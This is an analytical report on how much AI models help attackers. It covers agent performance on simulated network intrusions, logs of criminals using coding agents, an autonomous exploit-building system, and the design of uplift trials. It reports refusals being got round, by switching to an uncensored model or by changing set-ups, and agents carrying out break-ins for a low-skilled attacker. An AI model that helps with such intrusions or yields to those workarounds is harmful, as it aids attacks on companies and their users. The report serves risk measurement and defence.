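| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Booz Allen's main finding is that only one of the 18 models can carry out the full attack chain, but its own ranking shows four models reaching full control. The counts seem to differ because of how reliably the models reached full control and where they started. Claude Mythos succeeded in every attempt when given a foothold such as a stolen employee login, and it was the only model to succeed from outside without one. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need that kind of reliability, so "one in 18" probably understates how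 many of these models would be useful.

The index also gives Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 the same score, 38, although only Muse Spark 1.1 took over the network. Booz Allen says that models of every kind scored close to the maximum at finding a deliberately planted flaw. That is hard to reconcile with its ranking, in which eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws.

The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI-based cyber defence, and the report urges readers to adopt "counter-AI" measures immediately. This is no reason to dismiss the scores, because the company checked them against the network's own logs instead of relying on the models' claims. The prediction that most models will be able to complete the full chain within six months is more doubtful, because one round of tests can't show how fast the models are improving.

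### Harness, budget and missing defenders

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and instructions. For its main ranking, Booz Allen gave every model a plain computer to attack from and no extra software. When it added an attack harness to Claude Sonnet, the combination rivalled Claude Mythos. Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the ranking, had scored 13 without one. Some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing less often, because Booz Allen also found that a model may refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out in another.

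The token budget matters just as much. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, but it allowed up to 100 million on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. At that price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6 and 100 million about $230.

Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). A failed run shows only that the agent failed within its budget, and many attackers could afford a larger budget. Low success rates are also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time at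 $230 per attempt costs about $770 per success, if nobody notices the failures.

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had active defenders, human or AI, trying to stop the agent. In The Last Ones, the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its computers. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping an agent at each step of a 32-step attack, even an agent that never made a mistake would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

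Alias Robotics claims that automated defence greatly reduces attackers' success. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that success fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender responded. The company is describing its own product, and the wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up. Defenders also have to respond in time, and a security team that works only office hours could miss a 15-hour attack that starts at six in the evening and ends at nine the next morning.

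### Why people with chatbots did so much worse

In RAND's trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 agents could solve each of RAND's challenges in under an hour, so a difference in tasks can't explain why these agents did better than the people in the trial.

Newer models are the best-supported explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the chatbots in RAND's trial, and AISI also ran it as an agent on The Last Ones, but it did not finish. Its budget was only 10 million tokens, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed to finish with 100 million. Removing the person was evidently not enough while the models were too weak.

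Refusals probably explain a smaller part. The model refused at least one request from half of RAND's participants who had AI, while AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. But the participants without AI did no better on the harder chains, so refusals can explain only why AI didn't help more. Refusals could matter more with current products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent needs many responses to complete a long attack, so even occasional refusals could stop it.

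That protection may not last, because open-weight models, which people can run privately, are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on its short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to become able to solve something like Zero Energy during 2027.

The effect of human bottlenecks is harder to estimate. RAND's participants had eight hours to read answers, try them out and work out what had gone wrong, whereas an agent does all of this itself and can run overnight. But RAND's agents were also newer than its chatbots, so their better results could have come from the newer model, from removing the person or from both. No published study appears to have compared similar people using the same 2026 model, some as a chatbot and others as an agent. Zorz notes that AISI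 did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The tests also leave out some human work. In both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, the agent began with access to the internal network. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, then avoid or outpace any defenders. A novice may not know how to do either, and an agent that can take over a network from inside can't necessarily break into one.

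## Evidence from real use

Real attackers have to turn what they steal into money or intelligence, which agents on test networks don't have to do. Records of real use can cover this step as well as the break-in, but they almost never include similar people who worked without AI. They also mostly describe people who got caught, who may differ from those who didn't.

### 832 banned accounts

The largest published record comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

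Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network (lateral movement).

Anthropic also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

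The score adds together the threat the user seems to pose, the model's contribution, and the harm the activity did or could have done. It doesn't measure uplift, because only the model's contribution bears directly on uplift, and a rise in either of the other parts would also raise the total. Guru and colleagues added the three parts so that someone who built working malware but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it also means, as they acknowledge, that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

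Counting the users above a threshold can also make a moderate change look dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would increase the share above the threshold from 33% to 56%.

Users' requests changed much less than their risk ratings did. The median user employed 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits the company's view that attackers are applying AI later in their operations. Lateral movement is the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but it can't explain most of the jump in ratings. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement in the whole year, while about 94 more accounts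 were at medium risk or above in the second half than in the first, assuming the accounts were split evenly between the two halves.

Anthropic may also have become better at catching serious attackers, as Guru and colleagues accept. Suppose that 400 serious attackers and 600 minor ones misused the model in each half of the year. If the company caught 15% of the serious ones and 20% of the minor ones in the first half, it would have found 60 serious accounts and 120 minor ones, so a third would be serious. If it caught 38% of the serious ones and still 20% of the minor ones in the second half, it would have found 152 and 120, so 56% would be serious. These shares match the published figures, even though the attackers did not change. Detection would have to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise, but nobody outside the company can check how much it improved.

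Guru and colleagues also included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. Someone who hands a whole operation to an agent leaves far more detail than someone who asks for one script, so ambitious users are probably overrepresented. The 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people, since some criminals register accounts in bulk.

### Do novices now work like experts?

The least skilled users in Anthropic's data used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic argues that the gap is small because AI can now do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

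This isn't good evidence of uplift, because we have no matching count for similar attackers without AI and so don't know whether the gap used to be wider. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation. But investigators at that time usually had to infer an attacker's techniques from traces on the victim's computers. Conversations with a model also include techniques the attacker asked about but never got to work, so counts based on them will tend to be higher.

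The choice of accounts may also have narrowed the gap. An unskilled user who gave up after two crude questions would not have left enough detail to be included, so the novices in the dataset are probably unusually persistent. The most skilled attackers may be missing because they avoided detection or ran models on their own computers.

The number of techniques someone uses is also a poor guide to how well they use them, because a beginner and an expert can use the same techniques with very different results.

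Anthropic's ratings of users' skill correlated with the rest of the risk score at only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might give someone. But Anthropic had to rate each user's skill partly from activity in which a model had done much of the technical work, and mistakes in those ratings would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

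### Logs from attackers' own computers

Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that skill matters a great deal. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) examined prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Because these logs come from the attackers' side, they aren't limited to one company's customers or to accounts that a company had noticed. The attackers used AI to write malware, run criminal schemes on a larger scale and look for vulnerabilities.

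Novices produced malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices couldn't improve them. Advanced users produced sophisticated software with the models. Safeguards rarely stopped anyone for long. One attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. In another case, the model's objection came only after the attacker had the finished tool.

The two companies' findings are compatible, because a novice can try nearly as many techniques as an expert and still end up with much worse software. The Talos finding also doesn't mean that experts gain more from AI. If a novice goes from no program to a poor one, and an expert goes from a good program to an excellent one, both have gained, and comparing the finished programs doesn't show who improved more.

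Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that a low-skilled attacker had taken over. He gave Claude vague instructions and left it to look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and collect the data. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies.

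His lack of skill hardly held him back during the break-ins, much as tests of agents on practice networks would suggest, but it mattered more afterwards. The agents blocked many of his requests for ways to profit from the data, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education.

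Anyone who knows about him does so only because he made mistakes like these. An equally unskilled attacker who kept the agents on his own machine might have breached as many companies and left nothing for researchers to find. The number of targets also matters because 14 breaches in 20 attempts would be much more remarkable than 14 in 5,000.

### Exploits that attackers developed with AI

Google watches for misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025 attackers used AI mainly to work faster, and that state-backed groups largely failed to gain new offensive abilities from it.

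*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) reported the first case in which attackers had a zero-day exploit that Google believes they developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let someone who already had a user's password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once.

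Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had the tidy, heavily annotated style typical of language models, and it included an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also says the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners often miss. That makes it more likely that AI found the flaw, although people find such mistakes too.

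The exploit may never have harmed anyone. Google thinks its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably hindered them.

Investigators who use the style of code to judge whether AI wrote it will miss the AI's part if an attacker tidies up the code, and they may overestimate its part if a person wrote the program and asked a model only to add comments.

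### Attacks built from security fixes

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system that ran with much less human involvement. Its researchers had found a program called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The program ran around the clock, comparing popular website software before and after each security fix to work out what the fix had repaired. It then wrote an attack and launched it at sites still using the old version, without waiting for approval. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes attackers using such systems "all without human involvement".

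Comparing two versions of a program is a form of reverse engineering, and is usually easier than analysing a whole program because the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. The main benefit to the attacker is speed, since the attack works only on sites that haven't installed the fix. An organisation that installs every fix within a week is safe from an exploit that takes attackers ten days to build, but may be exposed for six days to one that takes them a day.

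In August 2026, security researchers used AI to build working attacks exploiting two flaws in an office printing system within a day of their disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a security firm saw an attacker, probably using AI, hitting hundreds of organisations.

It is harder to tell how much damage exploit_agent did. The server held data stolen from victims, so at least some attacks succeeded, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that the evidence doesn't establish how many sites were compromised. Google hasn't identified the operator, but someone who could build this system was probably already a competent attacker. If so, AI mostly helped an expert attack more sites, more quickly.

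Ready-made kits matter more for novices. In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets. In some of the intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours. In a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

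That measures harm, unlike a count of techniques. But a kit that novices can use may have other users too, and Google says both criminals and suspected Chinese spies have adopted such kits. The three-hour figure also has no comparison with the same attackers working without AI. The same is true of a case from Google's September report, described by ITPro, in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

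Google's monthly counts suggest that AI has sped up attacks on known flaws more than the discovery of new ones. Disclosures of new flaws and of attacks built on them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, not much higher than in 2025. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, so they probably account for some of the increase in disclosures.

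Google sells AI-based defences against these attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the threat, but its report also describes the attacks' limitations. The intrusions still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and the tools generate conspicuous traffic and sometimes pursue targets that don't exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. The November findings don't yet support that forecast.

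### Violent offenders who consulted chatbots

Police and prosecutors have also made public a few chat records left by violent attackers. On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity.

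ChatGPT probably saved the soldier some time, but he could probably have carried out the attack without it. He had years of military training and could have found the same information with a search engine.

In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A federal complaint cites records from an AI chat program in which he had looked for information about explosives. The complaint also accuses another man of supplying him with material for the bomb, so we can't separate the chatbot's contribution from any human help.

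Neither set of records shows what the attacker would have done if the chatbot had refused to answer. GAO's covert tests showed that chatbots can supply useful planning information, but these two cases don't show that anyone carried out an attack they couldn't have managed without a chatbot.

Chatbots will also appear in more investigations because more people use them. If 40% of adults used a chatbot, we would expect about 40% of attackers to have used one, even if it had never helped any of them. It would be stronger evidence that chatbots help if attackers with one carried out plans that similar people without one tended to abandon. Police records are of little help here because the police seldom learn about people who give up on a plan, including any who gave up because a chatbot refused.

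### From coding activity to finished software

Lawful software development provides better records of the steps between activity and results. Developers' tools log their work, and researchers can count the products developers release.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues put the number of pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers usually review before accepting it. In September Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who also tracked finished software, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise proportionately.

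A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much activity, and a 30% rise means 1.3 times as many releases. One reason releases rose less may be that the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and agreeing on it with colleagues, takes as long as before. On that assumption, the speed-up formula gives roughly the observed rise. If coding takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. With the 44% share from the 2019 study of Microsoft developers, they would rise by about 39%.

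This is only a rough check, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without getting more done. AI may also write code that somebody later deletes.

On the other hand, releases may have become bigger. With 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases, each release has about 2.2 times as much activity behind it. If even part of that extra activity reaches users as more features or fewer faults, the 30% increase in releases understates the gain. The download figure gives some reason to doubt this, since people don't seem to be using much more of the new software, but downloads also depend on how much software people want.

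A claim that AI makes developers nearly three times as productive may therefore be accurate for coding but greatly overstate the gain in finished software. Claims about attackers often rely on the same kind of measure, such as techniques tried, scripts written or exploits published. After flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, were disclosed in October 2026, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, most of them probably written with AI. A count of published exploits would have shown a huge increase in attackers' output, but the one real effect of these exploits was to waste the time of the security teams who had to test them.

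Attackers may still keep more of the speed-up than software companies do. A company that releases a broken product loses customers, so it has good reason to review every change. The operator of exploit_agent let the program attack without review, and an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt on one website fails. Mass attacks on unpatched sites will therefore probably speed up most, because each attempt takes few resources and the software can detect immediately whether it worked. Extortion and espionage will probably speed up less, because somebody still has to negotiate with the victim or interpret the stolen files.

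## How uplift should be measured

A sound estimate of uplift needs a planned trial, because logs and incident reports almost never show what similar people would have achieved without AI. The trial's result depends on choices researchers make before it starts: whose uplift to measure, what to compare it with, and which task, model, time limit and scoring to use.

Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what goes wrong with these choices in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets 33 rules drawn from medicine, economics and other fields, though nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them turn out better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report their biological and chemical benchmark tests. The standard doesn't cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives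 provisional advice on them from people who have run some.

### Whose uplift

Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use stand-ins, such as students or their own staff. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of an AI company may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with a security clearance may know more about the subject. Co-workers may also help each other in a trial meant to measure individuals.

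Uplift depends on skill at using AI as well as skill at the task. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that a person who had never used AI might gain little from it now but succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it later, but a trial of untrained people measures only how well they use it now.

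Training participants narrows this gap. Both groups need the same training, because a course for the AI group alone could teach that group something about the task. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring people's experience with AI before the trial and randomising separately within each level of experience. Otherwise, if 40 of 150 participants used AI every day, chance could put 25 in one group and 15 in the other.

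### Compared with what

A control group with ordinary internet access is no longer free of AI, because search engines show AI summaries and many web pages are themselves AI-written. Researchers can block the summaries but can't remove the pages. Some companies define the comparison by date instead, though nobody can fully restore the internet of an earlier year. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and McCaslin and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial that allowed "2023 level online resources".

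The right control group depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how much risk its new model adds should give the control group the older models that anyone can already use, while a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the risk overall should give the control group no AI. A trial with both control groups would answer both questions. Because every new model would also be compared with no AI, the trial would show when small increases from one model to the next had added up to a large one.

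Control participants may also use AI secretly. As one interviewee pointed out, people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10%, but a fifth of the control group uses it and benefits just as much. The control group then succeeds 6% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from 5 percentage points to 4.

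Restricted laptops and monitoring reduce cheating, and an amnesty at the end encourages people to admit to it. Some interviewees would then remove those who cheated from the data. This is risky because people who cheat may be unusually determined or unusually stuck, so removing them from one group undoes the random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines* instead makes the main comparison between everyone in the AI group and everyone in the control group, whether or not they used AI. A separate calculation can then correct for the cheating. In the example, AI use differs between the groups by 80 percentage points, so dividing the measured difference of 4 points by 0.8 gives the original 5 points. This correction works only if AI helps those who cheat about as much as it helps everyone else.

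Participants always know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect the result, because people with a new tool may try harder and people without it may get discouraged. Giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off makes the groups more alike, but participants can still tell which group they are in.

### On which task

A safe trial of dangerous work has to use a harmless substitute task, and researchers usually have to limit how participants can do it. For example, if a workshop supplies only rivets, a participant whose chatbot recommends welding can't follow the advice, even if it is good. The trial would then understate how much AI can help someone who is free to choose their method. One interviewee similarly warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

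Tasks on paper allow more freedom because they need no equipment, but many of the practitioners who advised McCaslin and colleagues found them "highly dubious" as substitutes for real threats. They recommended trying out a task on a few people first and consulting specialists throughout.

Several interviewees wanted research groups to share a library of standard tasks, which would spread the cost and make results easier to compare. The tasks would have to stay private, though, because a model could otherwise learn the answers in training.

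### With which model and safeguards

Companies often update a model without announcing it. While planning a cybersecurity trial, one interviewee's team noticed that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests, though its name hadn't changed. If a model is updated halfway through a trial in which everyone works at the same time, the result averages two versions of the model. If some of the AI group finish before the update and others start after it, they receive different treatments, and researchers who don't know about the update may attribute the difference in results to the participants. The company should guarantee access to a fixed version, and researchers should record which version each person used.

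A trial that leaves safeguards on may understate what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model. Researchers could therefore split the AI group in two and switch the safeguards off for one half. The difference between the two halves' results would show how much protection the safeguards give.

Giving participants access to several models may raise their performance, because they can ask one model to check another's work. This is realistic, since attackers can do the same, but it prevents a company from measuring the uplift from its own model. Practitioners also told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, while a few rely on it so much that they forget they can search the internet.

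### Over how long, and scored by whom

A trial that lasts a few days can't show what people would learn from AI over several months. A longer trial can, but it gives the developer more time to update the model and participants more time to cheat or drop out.

Pay also affects the result. A poorly paid participant may give up when the work gets tedious. If AI makes the work more pleasant, the AI group will persist longer, and some of the measured uplift will come from boredom in the control group, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay that suits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones, but Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat.

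If people grade the results, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends showing them the work in random order, without revealing which group produced it, and checking how well the graders agree. It also recommends choosing a single main outcome before the trial begins.

### How many people

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with the conventional 5% significance level. To detect a rise in success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

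n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. With 78 people per group, about the size of the RAND and Active Site trials, the smallest detectable rise is from 5% to about 19%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, the smallest detectable rise is from 5% to about 23%.

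The table shows how the number changes with the design. Every example is invented.

| What the trial tries to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the whole task | 5% | 10% | 430 |
| The same, if a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI | 6% | 10% | 720 |
| The same as the first row, with a 0.5% significance level | 5% | 10% | 730 |
| A smaller gain in success at the whole task | 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
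| Success at the hardest step alone | 30% | 45% | 160 |
| Average number of steps completed, out of ten | 5 | 6 | 140 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. That makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity, but in a safety trial, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. With 430 people per group, using the 0.5% level instead of the usual 5% would cut the chance of detecting a doubling from 80% to about 50%.

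A company that wants to show its model is safe has to rule out a dangerous gain. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a study would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance that its 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of 5 percentage points.

According to *Principles and Guidelines*, comparing how much AI helps novices and experts takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect, so a trial that needed 860 people in total would need more than 3,400. Most claims that AI helps one group more than another come from far smaller studies.

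### Steps, bottlenecks and repeated measurements

Counting completed steps requires fewer people because everyone provides some information, including those who never finish. The last row of the table is based on an assumed standard deviation of three steps, so a gain of one step is a third of a standard deviation. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programmers and found a similar average gain of 0.331 standard deviations.

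The meta-analysis found that this average hardly changed as newer studies were added, but it still included all the older ones, so even a large recent improvement would have moved it slowly. The meta-analysis's suggestion that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains therefore doesn't follow from this result.

Doing better on early steps may not lead to more completed tasks, so researchers need to report the success rate at each step as well as the average.

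A study can also test only the step where most attempts fail, giving every participant correct results from the earlier steps. In the table, AI raises success at this step from 30% to 45%. If a person has a one-in-six chance of completing all the other steps, end-to-end success rises from 5% to 7.5%. A study would need 1,470 people per group to detect that end-to-end rise, but only 160 per group to detect the rise at the single step.

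The bottleneck test can't show whether AI helps or misleads people on the other steps of the task. It also includes participants who would never have reached the hard step by themselves, and researchers may have picked the wrong step to test. Running a smaller trial of the whole task first would show where people fail.

Testing each person twice reduces the number of participants needed even further. Each person does one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, so differences in ability largely cancel out. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across participants, the ten-step example needs about 70 people in total instead of 280. But someone who learns a method from AI on the first task can still use it on the second, which makes the effect look smaller. The design also needs two equally hard tasks, and people who dislike working without AI may put less effort into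 the task without it.

### Felt speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by METR, shows why researchers can't just ask people how much AI helps them. The trial included 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task.

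The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. AI actually increased the programmers' working time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found the same 19% increase in task time, but with more uncertainty. METR's 95% interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase. A method better suited to so few programmers gives an interval from just below zero to 42%, so AI may have made no difference. The 20% saving that the programmers thought they had made is still well outside that range. The trial also can't show how often AI saved time, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. The share could be anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

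The result is now out of date, because the tools are from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

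Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning the tasks themselves and paying people well for a short, intensive trial. METR is considering both. Fixed tasks are less realistic than a programmer's own work, but participants can't withhold the ones that AI does best.

The measured uplift also depends on how researchers average task times. Suppose AI lengthens one task from one hour to two and shortens another from ten hours to six. The total falls from 11 hours to 8, a saving of 27%. But the geometric mean of the time ratios (2 and 0.6), which gives each task equal weight, is about 1.1, a slowdown of about 10%. From the returning programmers' data, *Counting the Bandages* reports a saving of 18% or 25%, depending on the method. Researchers should therefore choose the method before seeing the data.

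METR has also tried cheaper methods. Respondents to its May 2026 survey said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest ones. March 2025 fell within that trial, when AI was if anything slowing the programmers down, though the survey asked different people, and asked about value rather than speed.

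METR (2026) used a model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using a coding agent, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people choose to give an agent the tasks it is good at, and may give it some that they would otherwise never have done.

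### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model gives enough help, but rarely specify how much is enough. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry specifies whom the model helps (novices with a basic technical background) and the baseline for comparison (the tools of 2021). Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the test was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, it was whether a model could help people with limited resources in a way that added to expected harm on a severe scale.

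*Principles and Guidelines* says that a well-defined claim about uplift should name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. OpenAI's threshold omits the size and the period, and Anthropic's omits both of those and the comparison. A trial alone could not establish that Google DeepMind's condition is met, because expected harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and who is trying to stop them.

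OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is easier to test because it compares the model to a capable mid-career engineer working as an assistant. Evaluators could give some researchers the model and others a human engineer, then use a non-inferiority test to check whether the researchers with the model did at least nearly as well. OpenAI would still have to decide what the researchers should achieve and over what period.

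Critical thresholds that involve an AI completing the full cycle of work by itself need a different kind of test, because no person takes part. In biology, researchers could safely test only harmless versions of the work.

A company could make a threshold testable by attaching a number to it. For example, it could strengthen its safeguards if the completion rate on a stand-in task is at least 10 percentage points higher among novices with the model than among similar people with search alone. The model is under the threshold if the whole confidence interval for that difference lies below 10 points, and over it if the whole interval lies above. If the interval includes 10 points, the result is inconclusive, so the company should say beforehand whether it would then act as if the threshold had been crossed. Experts would still have to judge how well success at the stand-in task predicts success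 at the real one.

STREAM already asks companies to state which benchmark results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviewed reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and none fully described how the company tried to get the best performance from its model.

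Such omissions can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues examined reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so current reports may be better.

### A safe trial for each kind of work

None of the three trials sketched here involves dangerous knowledge. Each compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The AI-alone condition is included because a novice may do better by handing the whole job to an agent. People alone have the usual professional software and a search engine with its AI features blocked. The AI alone gets the same instructions, software and time limit, and attempts each task many times. Every trial includes novices and professionals and uses a fixed version of the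 model.

To measure uplift in technical design, researchers could ask participants to design a hand pump that lifts 20 litres of water a minute from a five-metre well and uses less than $150 of parts from a fixed catalogue. Everyone would have the same drawing software and simulator. A workshop that doesn't know where each design came from would then try to build it without asking questions. The main outcome would be whether the pump works on a test rig. Researchers would also record whether each design passed in the simulator, to see how often designs that pass there fail when built. If building every pump cost too much, the workshop could build a random sample from each group.

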